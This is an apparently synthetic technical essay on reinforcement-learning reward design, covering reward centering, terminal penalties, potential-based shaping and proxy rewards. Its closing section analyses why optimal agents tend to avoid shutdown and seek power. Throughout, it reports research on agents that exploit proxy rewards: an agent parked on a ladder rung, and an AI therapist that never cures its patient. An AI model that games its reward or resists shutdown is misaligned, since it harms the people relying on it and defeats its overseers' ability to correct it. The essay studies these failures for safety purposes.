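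Reward centering, the remedy that helped with large discount factors, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. In the example, it reduces the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Naik and colleagues also shifted all the rewards in a server-queue task by up to 8 in either direction. This substantially changed the performance of ordinary Q-learning but had little effect on Q-learning with reward centering.

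When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in their simulated robot tasks, standard algorithms failed in almost all of them, and some did worse than random behaviour. Centering removed the problem. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that one way of estimating the average reward, from the agent's prediction errors, can become unstable in deep networks.

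Centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward, can remove an agent's incentive to finish an episodic task. Naik and colleagues describe a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0, and the agent's total is the same whether or not it reaches the goal.

*ProRL* (2026) deliberately applies the same subtraction to episodes when training a recommender that plans a path of items for a user. Step rewards were positive on average, so the recommender could raise its total by making paths longer. With the mean step reward subtracted, extra steps no longer added anything on average. Path length was a distraction in this task, unlike in the grid, where the designer cared about how long a run lasted.

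### Ended runs earn zero

Adding a constant c to every reward within an episode can change how policies rank, because the rewards after the episode ends remain 0. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for training environments, represents the end of an episode in the usual way, as an absorbing state where every later reward is 0. This lets one formula cover both episodic and continuing tasks. If the designer also added c to those later rewards, the policies would keep their order under discounting.

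Suppose an agent earns r per step while a run continues and can end the run at any step. With discount factor γ, continuing forever is worth r/(1−γ), and ending is worth 0. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per step makes continuing worth 10, so the agent keeps the run going. A reward of −0.1 makes continuing worth −10, so the agent ends the run at once.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided it has an alternative with positive value. If rewards are always negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour, so the choice of range can affect whether an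 agent accepts shutdown.

Martin and colleagues use a model in which the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, and prove that death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions this interpretation and treats the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. An agent that treats it this way need not value the unknown at 0.

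A step penalty can give an agent a reason to end a run unsafely. In a small example from *ROSARL* (2023), the agent should reach a goal without entering an unsafe end state. It receives a penalty of 1 for every step and a reward of 0 once the run ends. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the best policy is to go straight there and avoid further step penalties. Heading for the goal becomes the best policy only when the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2. *ROSARL* bases the size of this penalty on the longest expected time to reach an end state, which is not finite in a task that never ends.

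Too large a terminal penalty can also keep the agent from ever ending the task. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, wandering forever has a discounted value of −100. If every available ending is worth less than that, the agent will wander forever, even though its undiscounted total falls without limit. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) derives a condition on the value of ending that prevents discounting from reversing which choice is better in this way.

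### How the zero distorts imitation

Some agents have to infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. One common formula for the reward, −log(1−D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. If the reward is 0 after a run ends, the first formula encourages the agent to prolong the run and the second encourages it to stop early, regardless of what the expert did.

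Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested the first formula with an untrained classifier that always gave D = 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and earned the same positive reward on every step. On the one-legged robot Hopper, where a fall ends the run, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed one trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

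The formula does harm when the task is to finish quickly. In another example, an expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but an agent could go back to the first state before finishing. The classifier gives the backward step almost no reward because the expert never takes it, but the agent earns the reward for the first step twice. With the values in the paper and γ = 0.99, the detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77.

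This also happened on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. With the positive formula, the agent completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 demonstrations. A third formula allows both positive and negative rewards, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its runs.

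Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by also learning a reward for the steps after a run ends. They gave the classifier a flag that marks a run as over, so it could learn whether the expert's runs normally end. A learned reward of rₐ per step in the absorbing state adds γrₐ/(1−γ) to the value of the final step. With this change, the arm quickly learned from human demonstrations.

The documentation for imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, points out that designers reveal what they want by choosing when a run ends. In CartPole, a run ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. The fix lets all algorithms exploit this hint equally but doesn't remove it, so a good score is still poor evidence that an algorithm can learn what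 people want in a task without such a hint.

The library's developers recommend runs of fixed length, and by default the software trains the affected algorithms only on those. If every run has H steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cH to every policy's total, so it can't change how the policies rank. But the library doesn't support endless tasks, because many of its algorithms don't carry over to them easily. Its users can test an agent meant for endless work only on a fixed length of that work.

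### Time limits that look like endings

In a fixed-length run, how the agent should act depends on whether the task continues after the last step. *Gymnasium* distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where the experimenter stops the run at a time limit. A racing agent should optimise for a set number of laps if the run terminates after them, but drive as if the race will go on if the run is only truncated.

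Pardo and colleagues used this distinction to train Hopper to keep hopping past its time limit. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of a state's value towards a target:

- If the task itself has ended, the target is r.
- Otherwise, including at a time limit, the target is r + γV(s′).

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for balancing a pole, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A state from which it can balance forever is worth 100. If the software records a time limit as termination, the target for the value estimate on the last step is 1, the same as if the agent had dropped the pole.

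This error gets worse as the agent improves, because better agents reach the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues found that, on several simulated robots, a standard algorithm at first kept up with a version that received the remaining time as an input, but then stopped improving.

They also compared three agents on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move cost 1, and a run lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have time to get there. An agent that knew the time left stayed still when both goals were out of reach. An agent that counted the estimated value of continuing past the limit headed for the larger reward.

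The third agent is the right model for endless work, but it can only learn about situations that occur in training. If a machine develops a fault after 500 steps of use, and every training run starts with a new machine and stops after 200 steps, the agent's estimates will never account for the fault.

### What a terminal penalty costs

The effect of a one-time penalty P depends on what follows the failure and how the designer adds up rewards:

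| Setting | Cost of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Restart after each failure, once every L steps on average | P/L per step |
| Failure state that the agent never leaves, average reward | Nothing |
| Discounting, failure after n steps | γⁿP |

When the environment restarts after each failure, an agent that fails every L steps on average loses P/L reward per step to a penalty of P. If failing earns more than that in extra reward per step, the agent will keep failing. Wan and colleagues compared penalties of 1 and 100 per fall for a simulated humanoid trained with the SAC algorithm. In 10,000 steps, it fell about 215 times with the smaller penalty and about twice with the larger one. The larger penalty made the humanoid much safer with almost no change in its other rewards, and the average penalty was about 0.02 per step in both cases.

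The larger penalty worked less well with other algorithms. With PPO, the humanoid fell about half as often, but its other rewards dropped by 18%. With DDPG, the four-legged Ant flipped over slightly more often.

Designers therefore can't easily tell which penalty will produce the behaviour they want. *RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) lets the designer set a maximum frequency of failures instead, and adjusts the penalty until the agent meets it. On Ant, a fixed penalty of 10 also worked well, but penalties of 0, 100, 250 and 500 all did worse. A maximum frequency is easier to choose than a penalty, but it still lets the total number of failures grow without limit.

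A restart can also reduce the agent's return without any explicit penalty. *ReBound* (2026) trains a driving agent that keeps driving after it recovers from each collision. Treating a collision as the end of the run would remove all the value of later driving. *ReBound* removes only the part lost to the delay, which is about 40% for a 50-step recovery at γ = 0.99. Treating the recovery as a single step would remove 1%. Lost time may be a reasonable measure of how bad a crash is on a test track, but not when the crash injures somebody.

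### When failure is permanent

Suppose a machine can safely earn a reward of 1 per step for ever. It could instead earn 1.1 per step with a 5% chance of eventually destroying itself, after which it earns 0. The safe policy's average reward is 1, and the risky policy's expected average is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so the risky policy has the higher average. A one-time penalty of a million for destruction would not change this, because any finite loss averages to zero over infinitely many steps.

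If every policy is certain to fail eventually, average reward is the same for a quick failure as for a slow one. Hisaki and Ono point out that any run that ends has an average of 0 under the usual convention, so a robot that falls after ten steps scores the same as one that falls after ten thousand. They use restarts to avoid this problem, but restarts don't help with a real machine that nobody can replace.

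Discounting keeps the penalty but shrinks it. At γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0066, so a penalty of 1,000 counts as only 6.6. At γ = 0.9, the weight is about 10⁻²³. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe, under its assumptions. The penalty needed grows exponentially with the time to failure relative to the agent's horizon, so it can be enormous for a short-sighted agent.

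### Three repairs

A designer can replace the one-time penalty with a penalty of C on every step in the failure state. In the machine example, the risky policy's average becomes 1.045 − 0.05C, so the safe policy has the higher average if C is above 0.9. If the chance of destruction were 0.1% instead of 5%, C would have to be above about 99. For any fixed C, the agent will still take a small enough risk in exchange for 10% more reward.

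*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the cost must be with discounting, if actions have certain outcomes and any unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. At best, the unsafe action earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C forever. At worst, the safe action earns the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

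C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 151 if failure can take up to 500. The method works best for dangers that appear quickly. For slow ones, the designer needs both a very large penalty and a way to predict failure far in advance.

Another repair uses differential value to choose between policies with the same average reward. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) first maximise the average reward and then the differential value, also called the bias. Suppose a robot has one chance to gain 5 in reward by breaking an irreplaceable instrument, for which the designer sets a penalty of 50, and the robot then works as before. Breaking the instrument doesn't change the robot's average reward, but it lowers the differential value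 at the start by 45, so the method prefers the policy that leaves the instrument intact.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes a series of such tie-breakers, each of which applies only to policies that are still tied on all the earlier ones. This strict order is their weakness, because a gain of a millionth in average reward outweighs a one-time penalty of a billion, even though the gain would take 10¹⁵ steps to make up for the penalty. The tie-breaker would not rule out the risky policy in the machine example, because the average rewards of 1.045 and 1 are not tied.

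Exact ties are also hard to detect when an agent has only estimates of the averages. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) covers environments where the long-run average can depend on the starting state, for example when some failures are permanent. Its method approximates the set of actions that preserve the best average, then solves a second problem with rewards based on the estimated differential values. The result should be close to the best tie-break if the estimates are accurate enough.

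The remaining repair takes failure out of the reward and sets a separate limit on the probability of ever failing. No gain in reward can then justify exceeding that limit. Limiting the frequency of failures, as Hisaki and Ono do, would not limit this probability, because a permanent failure happens only once and so has a long-run frequency of zero. But a limit on ever failing is very strict in a task that never ends, because any fixed risk per step above zero makes failure certain eventually. To stay within the limit forever, the agent has to keep reducing its risk per step towards zero.

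## Whether reward shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may never find the goal by trial and error. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles instead of reaching it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the theory of safe shaping to this failure.

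Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a fixed score Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ measures closeness to the goal, the cyclist earns extra reward for approaching it and loses that reward by riding away. By the theorem, the best policies stay the same whatever Φ the designer chooses, even a badly mistaken one. Conversely, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it or shifting all rewards by a constant, can make a different policy best unless the designer knows more about the environment. MONA's approval reward does not have the Φ-based form, because it is meant to change which policy training favours.

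### Cancelling the terms

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so only the two ends remain. Their effect depends on the setting:

| Setting | Shaping reward per step | What remains | Can it change the best policy? |
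|---|---|---|---|
| Endless, discounted | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −Φ(start) | No |
| Episode of n steps | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) | Yes, unless Φ(end) is zero |
| Endless, average reward | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Nothing per step | No |

In an endless discounted task, γⁿ shrinks to zero. If Φ is bounded (its size never exceeds some fixed limit), the last term vanishes and every policy's value from a given state falls by the same Φ(start). Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best policy. Single steps around a circle may still earn positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but an agent can't raise its total by circling.

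In an episode, the last term remains, and it depends on the potential of the end state, which the agent's actions affect. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first, which has the lower original reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

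Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that only pass through it. An earlier idea, to give no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because it leaves the term γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) in the total, which also depends on the agent's actions.

Setting the final potential to zero is wrong when an experimenter cuts short a run of an endless task. In that case the agent should add the estimated value of the last state, which under shaping is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ). The −Φ(sₙ) already cancels the leftover potential. If the designer also sets the final potential to zero, the −Φ(sₙ) has nothing to cancel, and the agent undervalues states with high potential.

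Some researchers deliberately keep a non-zero final potential. If the only reward comes from reaching a goal, a final potential of zero gives every run that misses the goal the same total reward, however close it came. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, wanted a more lasting push towards the goal, so they trained two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner still reaches the original optimum. This works well when training comes before use. In a system that learns throughout deployment, the first learner would still choose the actions, and the shaping may have changed its goals.

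### Average reward without an end

For average reward, the designer drops γ from the shaping formula. Over T steps, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). This sum is bounded, so its average per step approaches zero as T grows. Shaping therefore leaves every policy's average reward unchanged, as Dai and Walter (2019) prove in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*.

Shaping can still make the task easier or harder to learn. In one of Dai and Walter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 0.89 per step in one state and 0.9 in the other, and an attempt to switch states succeeds 5% of the time. Trying to switch doesn't reduce the reward for that step, so both actions give the same immediate reward and the agent can't tell from it which is right. If the better state has a potential of 0.1 and the other has 0, trying to switch gives an average immediate reward of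 0.895 from either state, while staying still gives 0.89 in the worse state and 0.9 in the better one. The right action now has the higher immediate reward in both states.

Dai and Walter measure difficulty by how much reward the agent loses while travelling between two states, compared with earning the maximum on every step. They use the pair of states for which this loss is greatest. In the example, shaping lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.1. In a large class of environments, shaping can at most halve or double it.

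A safety method that looks beyond the average loses some of this protection. Dewanto and Gallagher's method uses differential value to choose between policies with the same average reward, and shaping changes the differential value to

v′(s) = v(s) − Φ(s) + (the policy's long-run mean of Φ)

The last term differs between policies. In the earlier example, a robot can gain 5 by breaking an irreplaceable instrument, receives a penalty of 50, and then works as before. If every state with a broken instrument has a potential 50 higher than the same state with an intact one, shaping adds 50 when the instrument breaks and never subtracts it later. Breaking the instrument then raises the differential value by 5 instead of lowering it by 45, while the average reward stays the same. A learned potential might have this fault, though no designer would choose it deliberately. Calculating the tie-breaker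 from the unshaped rewards avoids the problem.

### Two ways to break the average-reward result

The simplest mistake is to keep the discounted formula after switching to average reward. If a policy's long-run mean of Φ is Φ̄, its average shaping reward is then

γΦ̄ − Φ̄ = (γ − 1)Φ̄

At γ = 0.99 and Φ̄ = 10, this is −0.1 per step. The discounted formula in effect subtracts 1% of the potential on every step. Under discounting, these subtractions cancel out the reward the agent got for reaching a high potential. Under average reward, that one-off reward doesn't change the long-run average, but the subtractions lower it because they continue forever.

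If Φ is 10 everywhere, the penalty is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. If Φ varies, the penalty pushes the agent away from the states the designer wanted to encourage. Suppose one policy stays near the goal, where Φ is 10, and earns 1 per step, while another stays where Φ is 0 and earns 0.95. The wrong formula lowers the first policy's average to 0.9 and leaves the second at 0.95, so the worse policy ranks higher.

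The same error appears if one keeps discounting but weights each state's value by the policy's long-run share of time there, because that rule ranks policies by average reward. The reverse mistake, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a discounted objective, favours states with high potential:

−Φ(s₀) + (1−γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The other failure occurs when the potential can grow without bound. Suppose an assistant keeps a permanent file of notes, and Φ is the number of notes in it. Under average reward, shaping adds 1 to the total reward for each new note. An assistant that writes a note every four steps receives 0.25 per step from shaping alone, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.25 per step in the reward from its real work.

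Discounting prevents this at γ = 0.99, because γⁿ shrinks much faster than the file can grow. With 99 notes on file, writing another gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0, and a step without a new note gives −0.99. The per-step penalty for notes already on file did harm under average reward, but with discounting it makes the shaping rewards add up correctly.

A similar problem could arise with Swimmer, the robot whose angle could grow without limit. If its potential rose with that angle, shaping would reward the robot for spinning forever, even when reward is averaged over time. Wrapping the angle to a single turn keeps the potential bounded, and a full turn then adds no net shaping reward.

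### Advice about actions

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, present their theorem as the first on shaping for average reward. Dai and Walter had already covered potentials that depend only on the state, so the new part was potentials that also depend on the action. With these, a designer can give advice such as "move right here". The shaping reward is

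F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

where a* is the best action in s′ under the original rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the differential value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. The theorem says that Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a) solves an equation the agent can learn from. The agent then adds Φ(s, a) back and picks the action with the highest sum, which is the best action in the original task.

The shaped task often has a different best policy from the original task, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Suppose there is one state, where action x gives a reward of 1 and action y gives 0.9. A designer rightly recommends x by giving it a potential of 1 and y a potential of 0. The shaped reward is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for x and 0.9 + 1 − 0 = 1.9 for y, so the correct advice leads an agent that simply maximises shaped reward to choose y. The stored values are −1 for x and −0.1 for y. Adding the potentials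 back gives 0 for x and −0.1 for y, which makes x the best choice again.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same instruction to add Φ back for discounted tasks. This step doesn't change which action is best when Φ depends only on the state, because it adds the same number to every action's value. The formula also requires knowing a*, so Jiang and colleagues used the agent's current best guess. The theorem doesn't cover errors in that guess.

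In the experiments, the advice was a rule such as "always stay in the kitchen". Software worked out which actions could never lead to a breach and gave them a higher potential than the rest. Jiang and colleagues compared this shaping with ordinary learning and with shielding, which blocks actions that could break the rule. They used three endless tasks:

| Task | Advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
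|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Stay in the kitchen | Shielding did well at once and shaping soon caught up | The corridor also needed cleaning, and shielding never found this out |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Keep the cart within the scoring range | Both did much better than ordinary learning, which usually left the range | The advised range was too narrow, and shielding scored less than shaping |
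| Reaching a rewarded square on a 6×6 grid | Move only down or right | Shielding did best | A wall blocked the way, and shielding failed to reach the best average |

Shielding failed because it removed the actions that would have shown the advice was wrong. A robot that isn't allowed to leave the kitchen can't discover dirt in the corridor. Shaping left every action available, so experience could outweigh the advice, and shaping still outperformed ordinary learning early on.

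In a second version of the cleaning task, the robot was told to keep a person in view, because dirt tended to appear wherever that person was. Shielding did best when the person was the only source of dirt. Both shaping and ordinary learning fell short of the best average reward, because the robot kept choosing some actions at random and losing sight of the person meant a large loss of reward. When the corridor also got dirty, staying there and letting the person leave was the better policy, and shielding again failed to find it.

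These results favour shaping for advice, but not for safety rules. The rules in the experiments were guesses about where reward could be found. A designer who adds a rule against entering a room with a gas leak wants the agent to obey it even if entering would earn more reward. But the agent can eventually ignore a potential whether it is right or wrong. Shaping may keep an agent out of danger while it learns, but if dangerous behaviour earns more of the original reward, the best policy is still dangerous.

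### Rewarding a means as if it were the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a small reward can distort an endless task when it doesn't take the form of a potential difference. Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Trying to move on succeeds with probability ε on each step.
- In the means state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
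- In the goal state, the reward is M. The agent always returns to the common state on the next step.

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.01 × (20 − 1)/1.02, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy reaches the means state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose a designer tries to encourage progress with a proxy reward that is 1 in the means state and correct everywhere else. Staying in the means state earns 1 per step on the proxy. Moving on to the goal earns only 0.01 × (1 + 20)/1.02, or about 0.21 per step, because each visit to the goal leads to a wait of about 100 steps in the common state. An agent that maximises average proxy reward therefore follows the worst possible policy, even though the proxy reward is 20 times as high in the goal state as in the means state. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the means state has the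 same effect.

The outcome is different in a short run. For an agent that starts in the means state, the proxy gives these scores:

| Score | Stay in the means state | Always move on | Better on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 10 steps | 10 | 22 | move |
| Total over 100 steps | 100 | 41 | stay |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 20 | move |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 41 | stay |
| Average reward | 1 | 0.21 | stay |

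In a 10-step run, one visit to the goal adds more to the proxy total than spending the whole run in the means state. An agent that knows how much time is left can do even better by waiting nine steps and then moving to the goal, for a proxy total of 29. Its true total is 11, well below the 19 it would get by going straight there but much better than the −10 it would get by never leaving the means state. In a 100-step run, the same plan still reaches the goal, but its true total is −79. A designer who tested only short runs might therefore miss the fault in the proxy.

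Resetting the world can also protect the agent. If the world returned to the means state after each visit to the goal, moving on would earn an average of 10.5 on the proxy, even in an endless series of runs. The problem arises because the agent can visit the means state as often as it chooses but can reach the goal only rarely. Marklund and colleagues identify this as the general warning sign, but they have proved their theorem only for the three-state example.

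That theorem concerns proxies that mix reward with value, so that up to scale and a constant shift

proxy = (1−β) × reward + β × value

Here, value means differential value under the best policy, and β is the degree of mixing. For any fixed β above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy the worst one. The proxy in the example has a β of about 0.1, and about 0.06 would be enough.

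This mixing can happen even when the designer adds nothing. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. People may choose partly by where each piece leads, but the standard method assumes they judge only the reward within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that with single-step comparisons and unlimited data, the method learns the value function as the reward. At ε = 1/100, using this reward produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

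Shaping with the same value function would have been harmless. Setting Φ equal to v gives a reward of r + v(s′) − v(s), which leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. The agent then gets extra reward for arriving in the means state but none for staying there. The problem comes from rewarding the agent for a state's value on every step instead of for the change in value.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns to reward short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. It might produce such periods for ever without curing the patient, because a cure would end its supply of reward. A company would probably notice and fix that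 fault, but might then have to fix the next one in the same way.

### Potentials that change during learning

A fixed potential may become outdated in a long deployment. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. If Φₖ is the version in use at step k, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The terms still cancel, because the shaping reward subtracts the same version of each potential that it added earlier. In an endless task, the potentials must also stay within a fixed limit at all times.

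Using the wrong version of the potential can create a permanent source of reward. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is 1 for state B and 0 for state A at even steps, and the reverse at odd steps. If the software uses the new version for both terms of the shaping reward, an agent that always moves to the state whose potential has just become 1 earns 1 on every step. With the right versions, it earns 1 − 1 = 0.

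Bahrpeyma describes a subtler form of this mistake. Many agents store old experience and learn from it again. If the software recalculates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential function is valid shaping at that moment, but each later revision of the function changes the problem the agent is learning to solve.

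*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to update the potential throughout training, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on tasks with many turns, estimates potentials from groups of runs and uses the differences between them to assign credit to individual steps. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential added to the reward, so it doesn't automatically cover this use. Wang and colleagues don't claim invariance for the rewards that their language models write, which include penalties for lack of progress and don't follow the potential formula.

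Bonuses for exploring new situations are harder to add without changing the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) subtracts these bonuses at the end of the episode, which an endless task never reaches. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) needs no episodes and uses the agent's value estimates to correct any bonus that would make a worse action look better. According to Bahrpeyma, its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, which may never happen with a continual learner.

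Another approach gradually reduces the shaping to zero. Its developers turned to it after showing that an earlier method, which converts any advice into a changing potential, protects only the first action of a run. Later actions may be wrong. Gradual reduction works if the agent needs help only at the start. An agent that keeps meeting new tasks would need new shaping each time, so there would be no point after which all shaping had ended.

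### What invariance means for a learner that never converges

The theorems compare policies but don't describe how an agent behaves before it finds the best one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) addresses part of this gap for agents that keep a table of action values. With a fixed potential Φ, a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by Φ, and the two behave identically under many common rules for choosing actions.

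The effect of initial estimates fades even if the agent never converges, provided it keeps trying every action. With a fixed step size of 0.01, an initial estimate keeps about 37% of its direct weight after 100 updates and almost none after 1,000. But when an agent meets a new situation in its sixth month, it starts there with new initial estimates, which the potential affects. In a world that never returns to an earlier state, the potential may influence almost every decision.

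Revising the potential can also disturb behaviour the agent has already learned. Suppose pausing for an inspection earns 1 and carrying on earns 0.8, both lead to the same next state, and the agent has learned these values exactly. The designer then raises the potential of the current state by 0.5, so the correct shaped values become 0.5 and 0.3. Pausing is still the best action, but the agent updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. Its estimate for pausing therefore falls below 0.8 while its estimate for carrying on is still 0.8, and it starts to carry on. It settles on pausing again only when its estimate for carrying on has fallen below 0.5. At a step size of 0.01, that takes about 90 skipped inspections, ignoring chance and any errors in the estimated value of the next state. If the designer raises the potential again every few hundred steps, the agent will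 keep skipping inspections.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further, because Wiewiora's result doesn't hold for them in general. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding a constant to the potential can noticeably improve learning in deep networks, although in theory it doesn't change which policy is best. Designers of an agent that learns while in use therefore need to test its behaviour after each revision of the potential, even when the theorem guarantees that the best policy is the same.

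## Whether agents still accept shutdown and interruption

Correct reward shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, but that policy may include stopping people from turning the agent off. In a run with a fixed end, the agent loses nothing if people turn it off after the last step, because it has already received every reward that counts. A continuing task has no last step, so a permanent shutdown always cuts off an unlimited stream of later rewards.

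An agent that maximizes average reward loses nothing from a single pause of any finite length if it then works as before. But regular pauses that take up a tenth of all steps and earn nothing lower its average by a tenth, and the agent would accept any one-off loss to prevent them.

### Counting the places where an agent can end up

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, compared shutdown with everything else an agent could do in the long run. Each policy leads to a long-run state distribution d, where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Its average reward is

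ρ = Σ d(s) r(s)

where r(s) is the reward for being in s. Shutdown is an absorbing state, so it allows only one distribution, with all the agent's time in that state. An agent that keeps running can usually choose among many.

Suppose an agent can reach ten states and stay in any of them forever, and one of them is shutdown. The agent does best by staying in the state with the highest reward, because moving among states gives a mixture of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest one. If the ten rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one reward function in ten.

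The result is different for an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent can enter shutdown directly but has to pass through a corridor to reach the other nine states. Let s be the reward for shutdown, c the reward for the corridor and M the highest of the other nine rewards. With discounting, shutdown is best if

s > (1−γ)c + γM

If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the averages of c and M are 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability that shutdown is best is 0.5 − 0.4γ. With 99 other states instead of nine, that probability is 0.5 − 0.49γ.

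| Score | Shutdown best, 9 other states | Shutdown best, 99 other states |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| γ = 0.5 | 30% | 26% |
| γ = 0.9 | 14% | 6% |
| γ = 0.99 | 10% | 1.5% |
| Average reward | 10% | 1% |

When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards of shutdown and the corridor, so how much it could do later doesn't affect its choice. This removes one reason to avoid shutdown, but the agent will still avoid it whenever the next step elsewhere earns more.

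The theorems of Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every way, so the rewards needn't be random. "Most reward functions" means that at least as many of these shuffles favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown. With ten states and ten different rewards, 362,880 of the 3,628,800 shuffles put the highest reward on shutdown. The more general theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions. If one contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled, most reward functions favour the larger set or are neutral between the two.

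Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best value the agent can achieve from there. They rescale it so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1, and leave out the reward for the current state. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, while a state from which the agent can reach and stay in any of nine others has a power of 0.9. But the action that leads to more power isn't always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action leads to more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is best for only a third of reward functions.

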